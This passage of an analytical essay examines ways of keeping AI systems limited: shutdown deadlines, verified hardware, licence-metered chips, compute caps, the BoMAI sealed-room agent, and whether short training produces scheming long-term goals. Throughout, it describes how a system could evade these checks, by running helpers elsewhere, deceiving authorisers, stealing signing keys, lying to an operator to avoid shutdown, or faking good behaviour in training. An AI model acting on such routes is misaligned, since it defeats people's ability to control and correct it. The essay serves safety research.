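Tyler's second remedy is for the machine to treat the helpers it makes as "somatic tissue", like cells of its own body, and switch them off along with itself. It should also keep track of independent subcontractors and tell them to stop. This works well for helpers that the machine builds, because they count as part of the machine, so running one on another computer breaks the hardware clause. The weak point is the distinction between a body part and a subcontractor. If only body parts carry a penalty, the machine gains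 by turning them into subcontractors, for example by giving a helper to a company that sells its services back. If the definition of a body part is too broad, the machine may treat the whole rented data centre as part of itself and shut it down on day 365, along with every other customer's work.

Regular inspection depends least on definitions, since people decide when to stop the machine and what to look for. However, inspectors examining the computer may miss a helper that runs somewhere else. The interval between inspections also has to be shorter than the fastest takeover, and one AI model took just over five hours to break into AISI's hardest test network. People also have to restart the machine after each inspection, so a utility penalty for running after a shutdown gives the machine an incentive to make restarting impossible. Designers who want inspections should therefore penalize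 only running after the final date.

### What a proof can cover

Limits on the machine don't depend on how the system values being off. In his 2013 account of safety proofs, Omohundro stressed that engineers can in principle impose such limits on any system, whatever its utility function. He thought proven limits on hardware, resources and shutdown would do a great deal to counter the drives, because they would prevent a system from gaining more resources. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he added that early systems should not replicate autonomously.

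Such a proof starts with a mathematical model of the computer, which sets out its possible states and how each instruction changes them. Engineers then state the property they want and derive it from the model. For a time limit, they could give the program a counter k that starts at N, falls by one at every step and halts the program at zero. If s is the number of steps so far, then at every step

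s + k = N

so when k reaches zero, the program has taken exactly N steps. A processor that takes 3 billion steps a second needs an N of about 9.5 × 10^16 to run for a year.

Proofs about large programs are hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker with only 300 lines of code. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust if they trust the checker and have specified the right property to prove.

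The counter proof limits steps, not time. If someone halves the processor's speed, the same program runs for two years instead of one, and the proof is still valid. The proof also assumes that the chip behaves like the proof's model of it. A cosmic ray that flipped one high bit of the counter could add 2^60 steps, or about 12 years.

Omohundro says that engineers can constrain a physical machine only with some probability. They can raise that probability through repetition. The early Univac I computer, for example, had two arithmetic units that each performed every calculation. If a machine has two counters that must agree, each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a trillion. But Omohundro warns that a system with a motive to escape will try to change these odds. If it can overheat the chip, for instance,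 both counters may fail together.

Errors can also enter between the program and the chip. Ken Thompson showed how to alter a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, so that it secretly added a back door to the Unix operating system. The altered compiler also inserted the trick into new versions of itself, so nothing suspicious appeared in the source code of either program. Even a flawless proof about that source code would not rule out a back door in the running system. Omohundro concluded that engineers need proofs at every level. As a fallback, he suggested that a system should shut down whenever a measurement of its surroundings leaves a narrow range, but this requires trustworthy sensors. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro still listed such sensors, tamper detection and a practical mathematical framework for hardware among the problems to solve.

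The fifth property in Omohundro's slides, which covers any computation the program starts, is even harder to prove. A commenter on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, a forum post critical of such plans, explains that engineers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that it never triggers an unknown fault in a database server on the internet would require a model of that server and of every other machine the program might reach. Proving the fifth property is therefore realistic for a program with no outside connections, but far beyond current methods for one that uses the internet freely.

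Omohundro replied in the same discussion that he aims to protect the infrastructure, including the hardware AI runs on, against AI. Proven hardware could then limit a system's computing power and its ability to copy itself. Another commenter objected that a hostile AI could build its own infrastructure in a hidden place. Omohundro agreed that this could be a huge problem, and said his final design requires all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure. He expected the period before that to be the most dangerous.

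### Building in stages

In Omohundro's 2011 roadmap, engineers first build a limited system, S₁, with proven safety properties on ordinary hardware. They use S₁ to design better hardware, whose behaviour is easier to model, and a less limited system, S₂, with stronger guarantees. They then use S₂ to help design S₃, and so on. They would also use S₁ to help work out human utility functions, a social contract for AIs and a "global immune system" against dangerous ones.

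The first step is the difficult one because S₁ would have to run on today's hardware. According to the same slides, that hardware "is not designed for accurate formal modeling", so the proofs for S₁ depend on the least accurate hardware model in the series. Yet S₁ has to be clever enough to design its successor and advise on human values, and the more capable it is, the better it may be at finding places where the chip differs from the model.

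S₁ also affects the world through its designs. If people build S₂ to its specifications, S₁ has in effect produced a helper system without starting any computation outside its own computer. Tegmark and Omohundro's version of the plan addresses this by requiring a proof that each design meets a specification people have approved. The proof is a good defence, but only against flaws the specification covers. A British research programme now has a similar aim. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* proposes using AI to speed up mathematical modelling and verification, partly to produce secure software and hardware.

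### Chips that need a licence

A less ambitious approach is to build a meter into the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides such a scheme into a licence, a meter that tracks use, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent in which customers buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip they already have.

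Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, details a design that places thousands of small security blocks among a chip's circuits. Each block controls some operation the chip can't do without, such as addition or the routing of data, and stores a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to an authoriser, who signs a licence valid for that number alone. After checking the signature, the block raises the allowance. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. Owners can't reuse an old licence, because the block's next random number will be different.

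Each licence-checking block needs about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. To use a chip without permission, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The chip stops if it doesn't receive a licence renewal, so the authoriser doesn't have to send an "off" signal to a machine that may be in a shielded room at an unknown address. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that such licences can work even for chips with no internet connection, if people carry the requests and renewals by hand.

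This would give Omohundro's machine a much clearer off state. Its owners could license a year's operations and then refuse to renew. The chip would stop whether or not the program believed it had played the real champion, and the owners could restart it later with a new licence. The design doesn't solve the identity problem, though, because a helper on an unmetered chip needs no licence. Petrie is also concerned with thieves and hostile states, and doesn't specify how the authoriser decides. A program on the chip can't cut circuits, but it might deceive the authoriser, or steal the signing key and produce unlimited licences. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign. He also recommends licences that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't stop legitimate work, but a system that misbehaves just after a renewal could then keep running for days.

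No such chip was available in April 2026, when Ansari reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). He classed on-chip metering as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and wide deployment another four years. On that estimate, even if leading chip firms had started that month, wide use would have come between late 2031 and 2034.

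A cruder version could come sooner. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter by Anthony Aguirre in *Keep the Future Human*, claims that the relevant chips already have the hardware for it. Ansari partly agrees, since the H100 has counters that track its operations. But its makers designed them for finding faults, and software can access them, so he considers them the weakest option against determined cheaters. They would be adequate for a cooperative company limiting its own systems, but unsafe if a system had a reason to tamper with them.

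Legislators have concentrated on where chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require exported AI chips to have built-in location checks, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The government would also study ways to prevent tampering and to check what the chips are computing, and could then require chips to include such measures within two years of the study. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) records that a House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. By July, the bill was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office.

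The location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip returns a signed message within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the sender. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports a demonstration of this method on H100s. The method would help to show that a particular chip is still in its building, but not which program the chip is running or what that program has started elsewhere.

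### A fixed cap and better algorithms

Authorities could also use meters to enforce a cap on computation. Aguirre proposes capping all the computation that goes into a model's output at 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of AI. He also proposes a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second for running the model. By his rough figures, reaching that speed would take about 100,000 H100 chips.

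A cap on computation limits how much arithmetic a system can do, but the danger depends on what the system can accomplish with that arithmetic. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the amount required falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a system under a fixed cap can match performance that originally required g^t times the cap.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Worth of the cap after three years | Time until it is worth ten times as much |
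|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| 3 times | 27 times | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 216 times | 1.3 years |

If algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, the authorities would have to cut a cap of 10^27 to about 3.7 × 10^25 after three years to keep it equally strict. At 6 times a year, they would have to cut it to about 4.6 × 10^24.

The true rate is uncertain. The rate of 2.5 comes from a study of image recognition that Aguirre cites, and he says only that a cap wouldn't stay useful for long if the most capable systems improved that fast. The rates of 3 and 6 are assumptions about faster progress. Past gains on one kind of task may not carry over to another, and a single discovery could make a year's progress much larger than the average. The highest rate in the table is 2.4 times the lowest, but because the rates compound, the resulting caps differ by a factor of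 nearly 14 after three years.

The slow arrival of metered chips makes this more serious. Ansari's timetable ranges from five and a half to eight years. Even if algorithms become only 2.5 times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would allow the equivalent of about 150 times as much computation after five and a half years, and about 1,500 times as much after eight. Aguirre allows for adjustments and accepts that caps will become harder to maintain, but he still regards them as a hard backstop. He expects his plan as a whole to gain both time and control over how AI develops. Developers may also get round a cap without any new discovery. Ansari mentions splitting a training run so that no one authority sees all of it, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

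A hardware limit can also become less effective when the system stays on a single computer. Omohundro's 2008 design fixes the chess machine's hardware but doesn't forbid better algorithms, and a confined system has a strong incentive to look for them. If it finds a method ten times as efficient, its one computer becomes as useful as ten. This is why his later list of properties also includes limits on self-improvement.

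### Weakness and motive

A meter or cap on hardware keeps a system too weak to do much harm, whatever its goal is. A time limit in the goal is meant to ensure that the system gains nothing from doing harm, even when it can. Better algorithms gradually undermine the protection that comes from weakness. They don't by themselves give a system a new goal, but they can make its existing goal dangerous, for example by making a takeover fast enough to finish before the deadline. The time limit also fails to protect if the designers specify the goal badly or the system doesn't have the goal they intended.

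*The advantage of not being open-ended*, a forum post, proposes giving a system a fixed budget of processor cycles. In its example, a system has 10,000 cycles to write a plan for improving a chess program. If people approve the plan, the system gets 10 million more, which it may divide between improving itself and improving the chess program. With a fixed budget, finding the best division is a fairly simple calculation, so a less capable program can check the plan before the work begins.

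A commenter objected that the goal is still open-ended. If a chess program can always get better, the system has a reason to look for ways around the budget. It might build a successor on another computer, talk people into giving it more computing time or exploit a bug. The commenter wrote that "we're just hoping that search fails", and suggested choosing goals that need only limited resources instead.

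That is the better foundation, but small budgets are more restrictive than the objection implies, because searching for a way out also uses up cycles. Ten million cycles last about 3 milliseconds on a 3-gigahertz processor, which leaves little time to plan an escape. Omohundro's chess machine would have a year on its computer, which at the same speed is nearly ten billion times as many cycles.

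## Can a time-limited system be proved safe?

Omohundro's chess machine combines a deadline with confinement to one computer, but he never proved that the combination works. The fullest attempt at such a proof is for a different design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), which Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). BoMAI is a learning system that works in a sealed room and counts only the reward it receives before the door opens. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it eventually earns at least as much reward as a person would and probably stops having any reason to seek power outside the room.

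BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it receives a numerical reward for its actions and learns to choose actions that earn more. A powerful reinforcement learner may find a way to get reward other than by doing its task. If it can overpower the people who issue the reward, it can give itself the maximum for as long as it runs. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI, Hutter's earlier mathematical model of an ideal learner, would eventually do this.

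### The sealed room

BoMAI runs on a computer in a room with a human operator. The computer has no outside connection and uses a formally verified operating system. At each step, BoMAI displays some text, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts for a fixed number of steps and also has a time limit. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step earns a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator begins it, and the door then locks again.

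The deadline is therefore an event rather than a date, so BoMAI has no clock to tamper with. Its safety depends instead on the room letting nothing out. An appendix to the preprint of *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) describes a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator types by interrupting laser beams, because the computer sits out of reach in a concrete wall. If air leaks into a vacuum, a failsafe erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, killing the operator. The appendix puts the cost within the budget of a nation or a large company.

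The argument that the room is sealed depends on three assumptions about physics. The first is that information can cross space only through waves in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. The second is that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with only a body and clothes. The third is that the operator can't control the emission of any particles with mass that pass through glass. The hardest leak to stop is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box. The design would dampen this vibration and then mask it with random noise.

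### Why power outside the room earns nothing

Suppose BoMAI considers persuading the operator to hire a burglar, who will break in and set every reward to 1. The operator can't contact a burglar while the door is shut. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time the burglar arrives, the operator has already entered every reward that counted towards BoMAI's choice. The burglar could raise the rewards of later episodes, but BoMAI gives those no weight. The plan would also reduce BoMAI's reward, because it earns nothing for the steps that remain when the operator leaves.

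The same reasoning applies to money, computers, copies and political influence. However quickly BoMAI could acquire them, their effects outside the room come too late to raise the current episode's reward. This is an advantage over an ordinary deadline, which is safe only if it is shorter than the fastest possible takeover. BoMAI may still seek power over the operator inside the room, because that can raise the current episode's reward.

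The argument shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI, but it doesn't show that BoMAI will believe this. BoMAI has to learn how its world works, and if its beliefs are mistaken, it might still try to reach the burglar.

### One model of the world at a time

BoMAI considers a vast collection of world-models, each of which is a program that predicts the operator's replies and rewards from the actions so far. Each model starts with a weight, and Bayes's theorem raises the weights of models that predict well. At the start of an episode, BoMAI picks the model with the highest weight, ν, and finds the plan π that maximises

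V = E(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)

where r₁ to r_m are the rewards at the episode's m steps, and ν supplies the probabilities.

This differs from the expected utility maximiser, which averages over everything it thinks possible. If the best model has a weight of 0.6 and a rival has 0.000001, BoMAI ignores the rival, even if the rival predicts that some strange action would earn the maximum reward. Shulman's doubt is therefore much weaker here. A far-fetched hypothesis affects BoMAI's plans only if it becomes the most probable model or is part of that model, and no episode can be worth more than m. The disadvantage is that BoMAI doesn't hedge. If a bad model is slightly more probable than a good one, BoMAI follows the bad model for the whole episode.

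### Learning from a human mentor

A learner also has to explore, because it can't discover what an action does without seeing someone try it. In the discussion under Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019), a forum post about an early draft, he explained why BoMAI shouldn't do its own exploring: a sufficiently curious agent would have to try killing everyone, in case that turned out to be a "weird cheat code". Instead, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions for some whole episodes. The probability of such an episode is

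p = min(1, η × IG)

where IG is the information BoMAI expects to gain by watching the mentor, and η is a constant that the designers choose. If η is 0.5 and IG is 0.1, the mentor takes over with a probability of 5 per cent.

Four theorems describe how well this works. They assume that the true world and the mentor's true way of choosing are both among the possibilities BoMAI considers. A program with access to random numbers must therefore be able to simulate the world. The starting weights must also have finite entropy, so BoMAI begins with a finite amount to learn.

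The theorem on limited exploration states that the expected sum of p² over all episodes is finite, so BoMAI relies on the mentor less and less. But the mentor may never become unnecessary. If p were 1/i in episode i, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the mentor would still run about 7 of the first thousand episodes and 14 of the first million, and the total would keep growing. Cohen and colleagues suggest dismissing the mentor once people are satisfied with BoMAI's performance, which gives up any guarantee of further improvement.

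Two more theorems show that BoMAI's predictions approach the true probabilities, both for what happens when the mentor acts and for what happens when BoMAI follows its own plans. The fourth theorem follows from these, because BoMAI chooses the plan that looks best and eventually judges both its own plan and the mentor's accurately. It says that, for any fixed margin, BoMAI's expected reward falls short of the mentor's by more than that margin only a finite number of times. The paper calls this human-level intelligence. It also predicts that BoMAI will do far better than people, but doesn't prove it.

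### The reward in the computer's memory

Accurate predictions aren't enough to make BoMAI safe. After the operator leaves, the episode's rewards are still stored in the computer's memory, where someone could change them. The reward might be the number the operator types in one world-model and the number that ends up in memory in another. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models have made the same predictions in every episode, so experience can't distinguish them. But a system that plans with the second model has a reason to send a burglar to change the stored numbers.

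Cohen and colleagues deal with this by giving the second kind of model a lower starting weight. Each program has an unlimited working memory that it can use only between episodes, and a small one of ℓ cells that it can use during them. It must output its predicted rewards during the episode. Its starting weight is proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 1/2, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024.

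The model of typed rewards can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens and then update it in the unlimited memory. But to predict a reward that depends on the burglar, the model of stored rewards has to compute during the episode what the operator and the burglar will do afterwards, which should take extra cells.

The word "should" marks the proof's most important assumption, which the paper calls the Space Requirements Assumption. The paper calls a model "benign" if, in that model, an episode's reward does not depend on outside events that BoMAI's actions in that episode influence. The assumption is that a model that is not benign, but is accurate enough about what actually happens, needs more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model does.

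The safety theorem follows from this assumption. The most probable model eventually becomes as accurate as the assumption requires. If β is small enough, that model probably also uses no more memory than the true one, in which case it must be benign. So there is probably some episode after which BoMAI always plans with a benign model, and the probability of this approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

The assumption is plausible, since modelling a room and a city should take more memory than modelling the room alone. But the comparison is with a perfect model of the room, including the operator's brain. A slightly less accurate model might save memory on the brain and use it for a rough model of the city. The assumption rules this out for sufficiently accurate models, but nobody has proved it.

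The evidence for this assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful neural-network agents for ten simulated control tasks, using the width of each network's largest layer as a rough measure of memory. The widths ranged from 8 to 24 for tasks with two to four state variables, and were 400 and 1,600 for two walking tasks with 24 variables. Memory tended to grow with the size of the environment, but it differed by a factor of four between the two walking tasks, whose environments were the same size. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it, but the researchers found no such data. They present their own comparison only as a sign that the assumption is testable.

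*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), an extended version of the paper, changes how memory is measured. A program can store information in its internal states as well as in memory cells, and doubling the number of states is equivalent to adding one cell. The new penalty counts both, so using 1,024 states in place of ten cells doesn't avoid it.

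Both versions also assume that nobody has tampered with the computer that runs BoMAI. The researchers point out that all results in computer science assume this. The assumption matters more here than usual, though, because a successful break-in to tamper with the computer would be evidence for the dangerous model.

### Before the guarantee applies

"Asymptotically" in the paper's title means that the result applies to the long run. The theorem shows that a safe period will probably begin, but not when. It would hold even if BoMAI planned with a dangerous model for its first million episodes, and one of those episodes might be enough to cause a disaster.

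Designers also cannot calculate how small β has to be. In the proof, the chance of failure is below one in 1,000 if the true model starts with more than 1,000 times the combined weight of all the models that use more memory. Nobody can check whether this condition holds, because nobody knows the true model.

Designers could choose a very small β to be safe, but this slows learning. Suppose an accurate model needs 1,000 more cells than a crude one and assigns twice as much probability to what happens in each episode. With β at 1/2, the accurate model catches up after 1,000 episodes, or less than three years at one episode a day. With β at 1/1,000, it catches up after about 10,000 episodes, or 27 years.

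Cohen's draft used other methods to rule out models of stored rewards, and one commenter argued that a result of this kind didn't need them. A model that leads BoMAI to tamper with its memory makes a prediction that the true model doesn't, so it loses weight whenever BoMAI acts on it and can lead to tampering only a finite number of times. Cohen replied that he wanted a result that didn't depend on the system trying dangerous things first. That is also a good reason for the later memory penalty, but the theorem doesn't show that the early episodes are any safer.

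The argument that BoMAI is safe in its early episodes is informal. BoMAI should learn quickly that it gets no reward after the door opens, and the mentor can demonstrate this many times. BoMAI never observes the outside world directly, so Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn this well before it knows enough to make elaborate plans there. This order of learning seems likely, and Cohen suspects that BoMAI would be unambitious for its whole lifetime.

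Cohen also considered having the mentor run all of the early episodes. However, BoMAI learns how accurate its predictions about its own plans are by carrying out those plans, so a longer period under the mentor also delays the point at which those predictions become reliable. Cohen thought BoMAI would be dangerous during this gap only if it were confused, like a self-driving car that misreads the road.

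Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI safety, suggested that errors could also be deliberate. The most probable model might be a program that simulates intelligent aliens, who predict the operator accurately for years and then use their influence over BoMAI to take control of our world. The draft penalised slow programs, so Cohen answered that this one would lose to a faster program that made the same predictions without the aliens. Dai replied that the program with the aliens might be shorter, and the draft favoured short programs too. Cohen conceded that he couldn't rule out every version of the problem. He later replaced the penalty on slowness with the one on memory. The published version relies on the Space Requirements Assumption to exclude the aliens too.

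### Pleasing the operator

Even in the long run, BoMAI maximises the reward typed in by a human operator, whom it can influence. Dai pointed out that it would manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about what happens to the operator. He expected manipulation to be difficult, and argued that a failure would not be catastrophic, so people could keep improving the set-up. For example, a second person could watch the operator and end the episode at any sign of hypnosis.

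Dai objected that repeated attempts increase the danger. Suppose one in 100 forms of manipulation would have catastrophic effects after the operator left, and BoMAI switches to a random new form after each repair. The chance of a catastrophic form is 1 per cent on the first attempt, but about 39 per cent over 50. Cohen wasn't convinced, because BoMAI gains nothing from the catastrophe and would cause one only by accident.

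Another commenter thought BoMAI was safe because it could manipulate its operator. If deceiving the operator is the easiest way to get full reward, BoMAI will never attempt anything harder, such as breaking out of the room. In that case, making the operator harder to deceive would make a breakout more attractive. Cohen replied that the safety comes from the sealed room, which makes outside power useless to BoMAI. Their underlying disagreement is about how secure the room is. The commenter didn't trust a locked door to hold a superintelligence, and Cohen accepted that the design is unsafe if the room isn't secure.

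The door also gives BoMAI a reason to keep the operator inside. In Dai's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If BoMAI truthfully says yes, the operator leaves. In an episode of 100 steps, telling the truth at step 10 limits BoMAI's reward to about 10, while false reassurance could earn it nearly 100. So even a system with no interest in the outside world can resist an early shutdown by lying. Dai suggested letting the operator give a single reward for the whole episode, at any time, which would remove the incentive to prolong the conversation. Cohen agreed that this was possible.

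A proof of safety wouldn't make BoMAI's answers true. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected that BoMAI gives answers that look good to a person but may not be good. The operator has to judge them before leaving the room, so BoMAI is rewarded for a proposed cancer treatment before anyone has tried it. Cohen replied that people can learn across episodes. A cancer researcher could test a proposal outside, find that it fails and return better able to judge the next one. The researcher could also ask BoMAI, in a new episode, for the best argument against its own proposal.

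This is slow, because the argument against the proposal also only needs to be good enough to convince the operator. Checking it requires a counter-argument, which must itself be checked. If each argument had three possible replies, there would be 3^10, or about 59,000, sequences of ten replies to consider. Cohen hoped that operators would get better at recognising good reasoning along the way and so wouldn't need to search them all.

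Cohen and colleagues described two variants in 2021 that are meant to produce correct answers. One is based on AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who wins. Ordinarily, either system would gain by seizing enough power to settle the debate in its favour. In the boxed version, both systems lose if the door opens before the debate ends. This removes the reason to seek power outside, but the more persuasive side may still win when it is wrong.

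In the other variant, BoMAI's score depends on the operator's prediction instead of a reward from the operator. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of an event and types a probability q that it will happen. BoMAI's score is log q if the event happens and log(1 − q) if it doesn't. If the event happens, moving the operator from 0.5 to 0.8 improves the score from −0.69 to −0.22, so BoMAI has a reason to tell the operator things that lead to better predictions. It predicts the outcomes with a model in which its own actions can't affect them, so it doesn't try to rig them. Cohen noticed that in an early form of this idea, a system asked how to cure cancer might teach the operator some economics, if that would help more with the kinds of prediction it expected the operator to make.

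### Advice that leaves the room

People would build BoMAI to use its answers, so its influence can't be confined to the room where it runs. One commenter imagined it convincing its operator to build wind farms. Years later, the turbines have killed so many birds that pests multiply. BoMAI had no reason to cause or prevent this. If a harmless plan and a harmful one earn the same expected reward, the algorithm picks between them arbitrarily.

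Dai worried more that BoMAI, to win the operator's approval, might produce a false but extremely persuasive view of the world, which the operator would then spread. Cohen replied that surprising harms are much less likely when nothing is optimising for them. He also admitted that side effects can't be ruled out in general, since the only reason to use the system is its effects outside the room. His first point is fair for harms unrelated to persuasion, but weaker for a persuasive falsehood, because the qualities that convince one operator may also help the idea spread.

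The paper raises the possibility that BoMAI could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. The paper argues that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so an operator who does nothing there defeats the threat. This works if the operator recognises the threat and can resist acting on anything else from that episode, but it means giving up any useful advice the episode produced.

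### From the theorem to a working machine

No computer could run BoMAI, which would have to compare every program that might describe the world and then search every possible plan for the episode. Even with only two possible actions at each step, an episode of 100 steps has 2^100, or about 10^30, sequences of actions. Its designers call it "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, an exhaustive method of searching games that long predates practical programs such as AlphaZero. They hope practical systems can use the same sealed room and a reward that stops when the door opens.

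A practical system could easily use the same room as BoMAI, but the safety proof would not apply to it. The proof requires that the true world be among the possibilities BoMAI considers and that BoMAI find the exact best plan, and a practical system would meet neither condition. Cohen suggested replacing the exhaustive search with a method that samples promising plans, and said researchers would then have to check that each approximation was still safe. He was particularly concerned that an approximation might let in subprograms with their own goals. BoMAI's formula makes it count only the current episode, but a neural network trained on short episodes has no such formula to guarantee what it will pursue.

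## Does training on short tasks produce short-term goals?

Developers train modern AI systems instead of writing utility functions into them. They build a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and reward it when it does what they want. After each batch of attempts, a procedure called gradient descent adjusts the numbers slightly to make rewarded behaviour more likely. If goals form during training, nobody can simply look them up in the finished network.

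Omohundro could write a one-year limit into his chess machine's utility function, but someone who trains a network can only stop giving reward for what happens after a certain point and hope that the network comes to care about the same period. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an Alignment Forum post co-written by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, therefore distinguishes reward, which the training environment gives to a system, from utility, which the system tries to maximise. Myopic training limits reward to the current step or episode. It may or may not produce a myopic system, whose utility has the same limit.

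### Ten minutes of gold coins

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training in order to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people use "episode" for two different things. The intuitive episode is whatever natural unit the developers choose, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training penalises a system for ignoring the consequences of its actions. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivised episode may be much shorter than six months but can't be longer, because nothing that happens after 1 July affects how the network is adjusted.

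In Carlsmith's example, developers train a system to collect as many gold coins as it can within ten minutes. The system might learn to want coins only within those ten minutes, or to want them for ever. Both goals give it a reason to collect coins during training, so both can earn the same reward. Gradient descent responds only to what happens in the ten minutes, so it doesn't push the system away from either goal. But after training, a system that wants coins for ever has the same reasons to stay switched on and gather resources as the unlimited chess robot.

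Carlsmith compares training on short tasks to evolution. Evolution has been running for only a few billion years, so it can't have selected people for the effects of their actions a trillion years from now, yet some people care about the very distant future.

Training may even favour a goal with no time limit. "Collect coins" is simpler than "collect coins until the ten minutes are up", and a simpler goal might leave more of the network free for collecting them. Developers may also encourage long-term goals deliberately. A company that wants long-term profit could reward a system immediately for decisions that seem likely to produce it. If the people giving the rewards judge well, the system that earns the most may be one that aims at long-term profit, even though every reward arrives within minutes.

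### Counting the goals that work

A more general argument is that training on short tasks is more likely to produce long-term goals than short-term ones. Suppose a capable system's goal is to have as many paperclips as possible over all time, but its developers are training it to collect coins. If it understands this, it has a reason to collect them, because gradient descent would otherwise change its goal and fewer paperclips would exist in the long run. The same reasoning applies if its goal is to have stamps or political influence. Almost any long-term goal can therefore lead to good performance in training.

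Unlike a system with a long-term goal, a system that wants paperclips in the next ten minutes loses nothing if training changes its goal afterwards, so it makes paperclips and earns no reward. Only a few short-term goals, such as wanting coins or wanting the reward itself, lead to good performance. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are 1,000 things a system might want, each in a short-term and a long-term version. Perhaps two of the short-term goals would earn a high reward, while nearly all of the long-term ones would.

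This argument wrongly treats a count of goals as a probability. Gradient descent makes small changes to an existing network and tends to keep those that improve performance at the time, rather than picking a finished goal at random. Early in training, the network doesn't know what training is, so wanting paperclips doesn't help it collect coins, while a tendency to move towards coins improves performance immediately. By the time the network understands its situation, it may already have a short-term goal that works, and training puts no direct pressure on it to change a goal that gets full reward. *Open Problems with Myopia* makes a similar point about the goal of doing well in training for its own sake, which it describes as more complicated than most alternatives and unlikely to result from a series of small improvements.

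A system with an unrelated long-term goal, such as making paperclips, also has to work out in every episode that collecting coins will eventually lead to more paperclips. This reasoning takes computation and can go wrong, and a system whose goal is to collect coins can skip it.

These replies count against nearly all of the 1,000 long-term goals, but not against the one in Carlsmith's example, which is wanting coins for ever. A model with that goal would earn reward from the first day of training, and would seek coins for their own sake rather than as a means to paperclips. The goal differs from the intended one only in having no end date. That makes it a more serious worry than a secret wish for paperclips, and the counting argument does little to explain it.

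Developers can't easily check which goal training has produced, because a system with any of the candidate goals will behave the same way as long as it believes that performing well serves its goal. There is also little evidence about which goals large networks tend to learn, so neither short training tasks nor the greater number of possible long-term goals justifies a confident prediction about which kind a system will learn.

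### Cooperation between episodes

Training sometimes rewards a system for looking beyond the episode without the developers noticing. Carlsmith describes a test in which, each day, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward for itself or give 10 units to the next day's agent. The developers call each day an episode. If training really counts only that day's reward, the agent should learn to take the 1 unit.

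Krueger and colleagues ran this test on simple agents in 2020. Carlsmith reports that agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely when they earn more, learned to take the unit. Taking earns today's agent one more unit than giving, whether yesterday's agent was generous (11 versus 10) or selfish (1 versus 0).

Another method, Q-learning, sometimes produced cooperation. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that have followed it so far. If an agent takes for a long stretch and then gives for another, it earns about 1 unit a day while taking and about 10 while giving. Its estimates then favour giving, even though taking would earn 1 unit more on any particular day. In one experiment, three of five agents learned to take, but the other two gave almost 90 per cent of the time, which benefited later episodes even though the algorithm was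 designed to ignore them.

Developers can create the same pressure by choosing between whole systems. Carlsmith imagines 1,000 agents that each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy game, and developers who keep the agent that does best in the last game. An agent that could sacrifice early games to do better in the last one would have an advantage. Krueger and colleagues found that one form of selection between agents favoured cooperation in their test. Carlsmith expects such selection to be weaker than gradient descent in many cases.

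Language models learn by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In the usual architecture, the work a model does on one token can help it with later ones, and training rewards it for that. A developer who treated each token as a separate episode would therefore wrongly conclude that the model had never had an incentive to look ahead.

Carlsmith is unsure even about policy gradients. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that yesterday's agent was generous or selfish. It then expects 5 units from giving and 6 from taking. If it gives and receives 10, a method that updates on the difference between actual and expected reward may strengthen the habit of giving, at least at first. He recommends studying the details of each training process and running experiments, which is sensible because the choice of algorithm mattered so much in the daily test.

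### The button test

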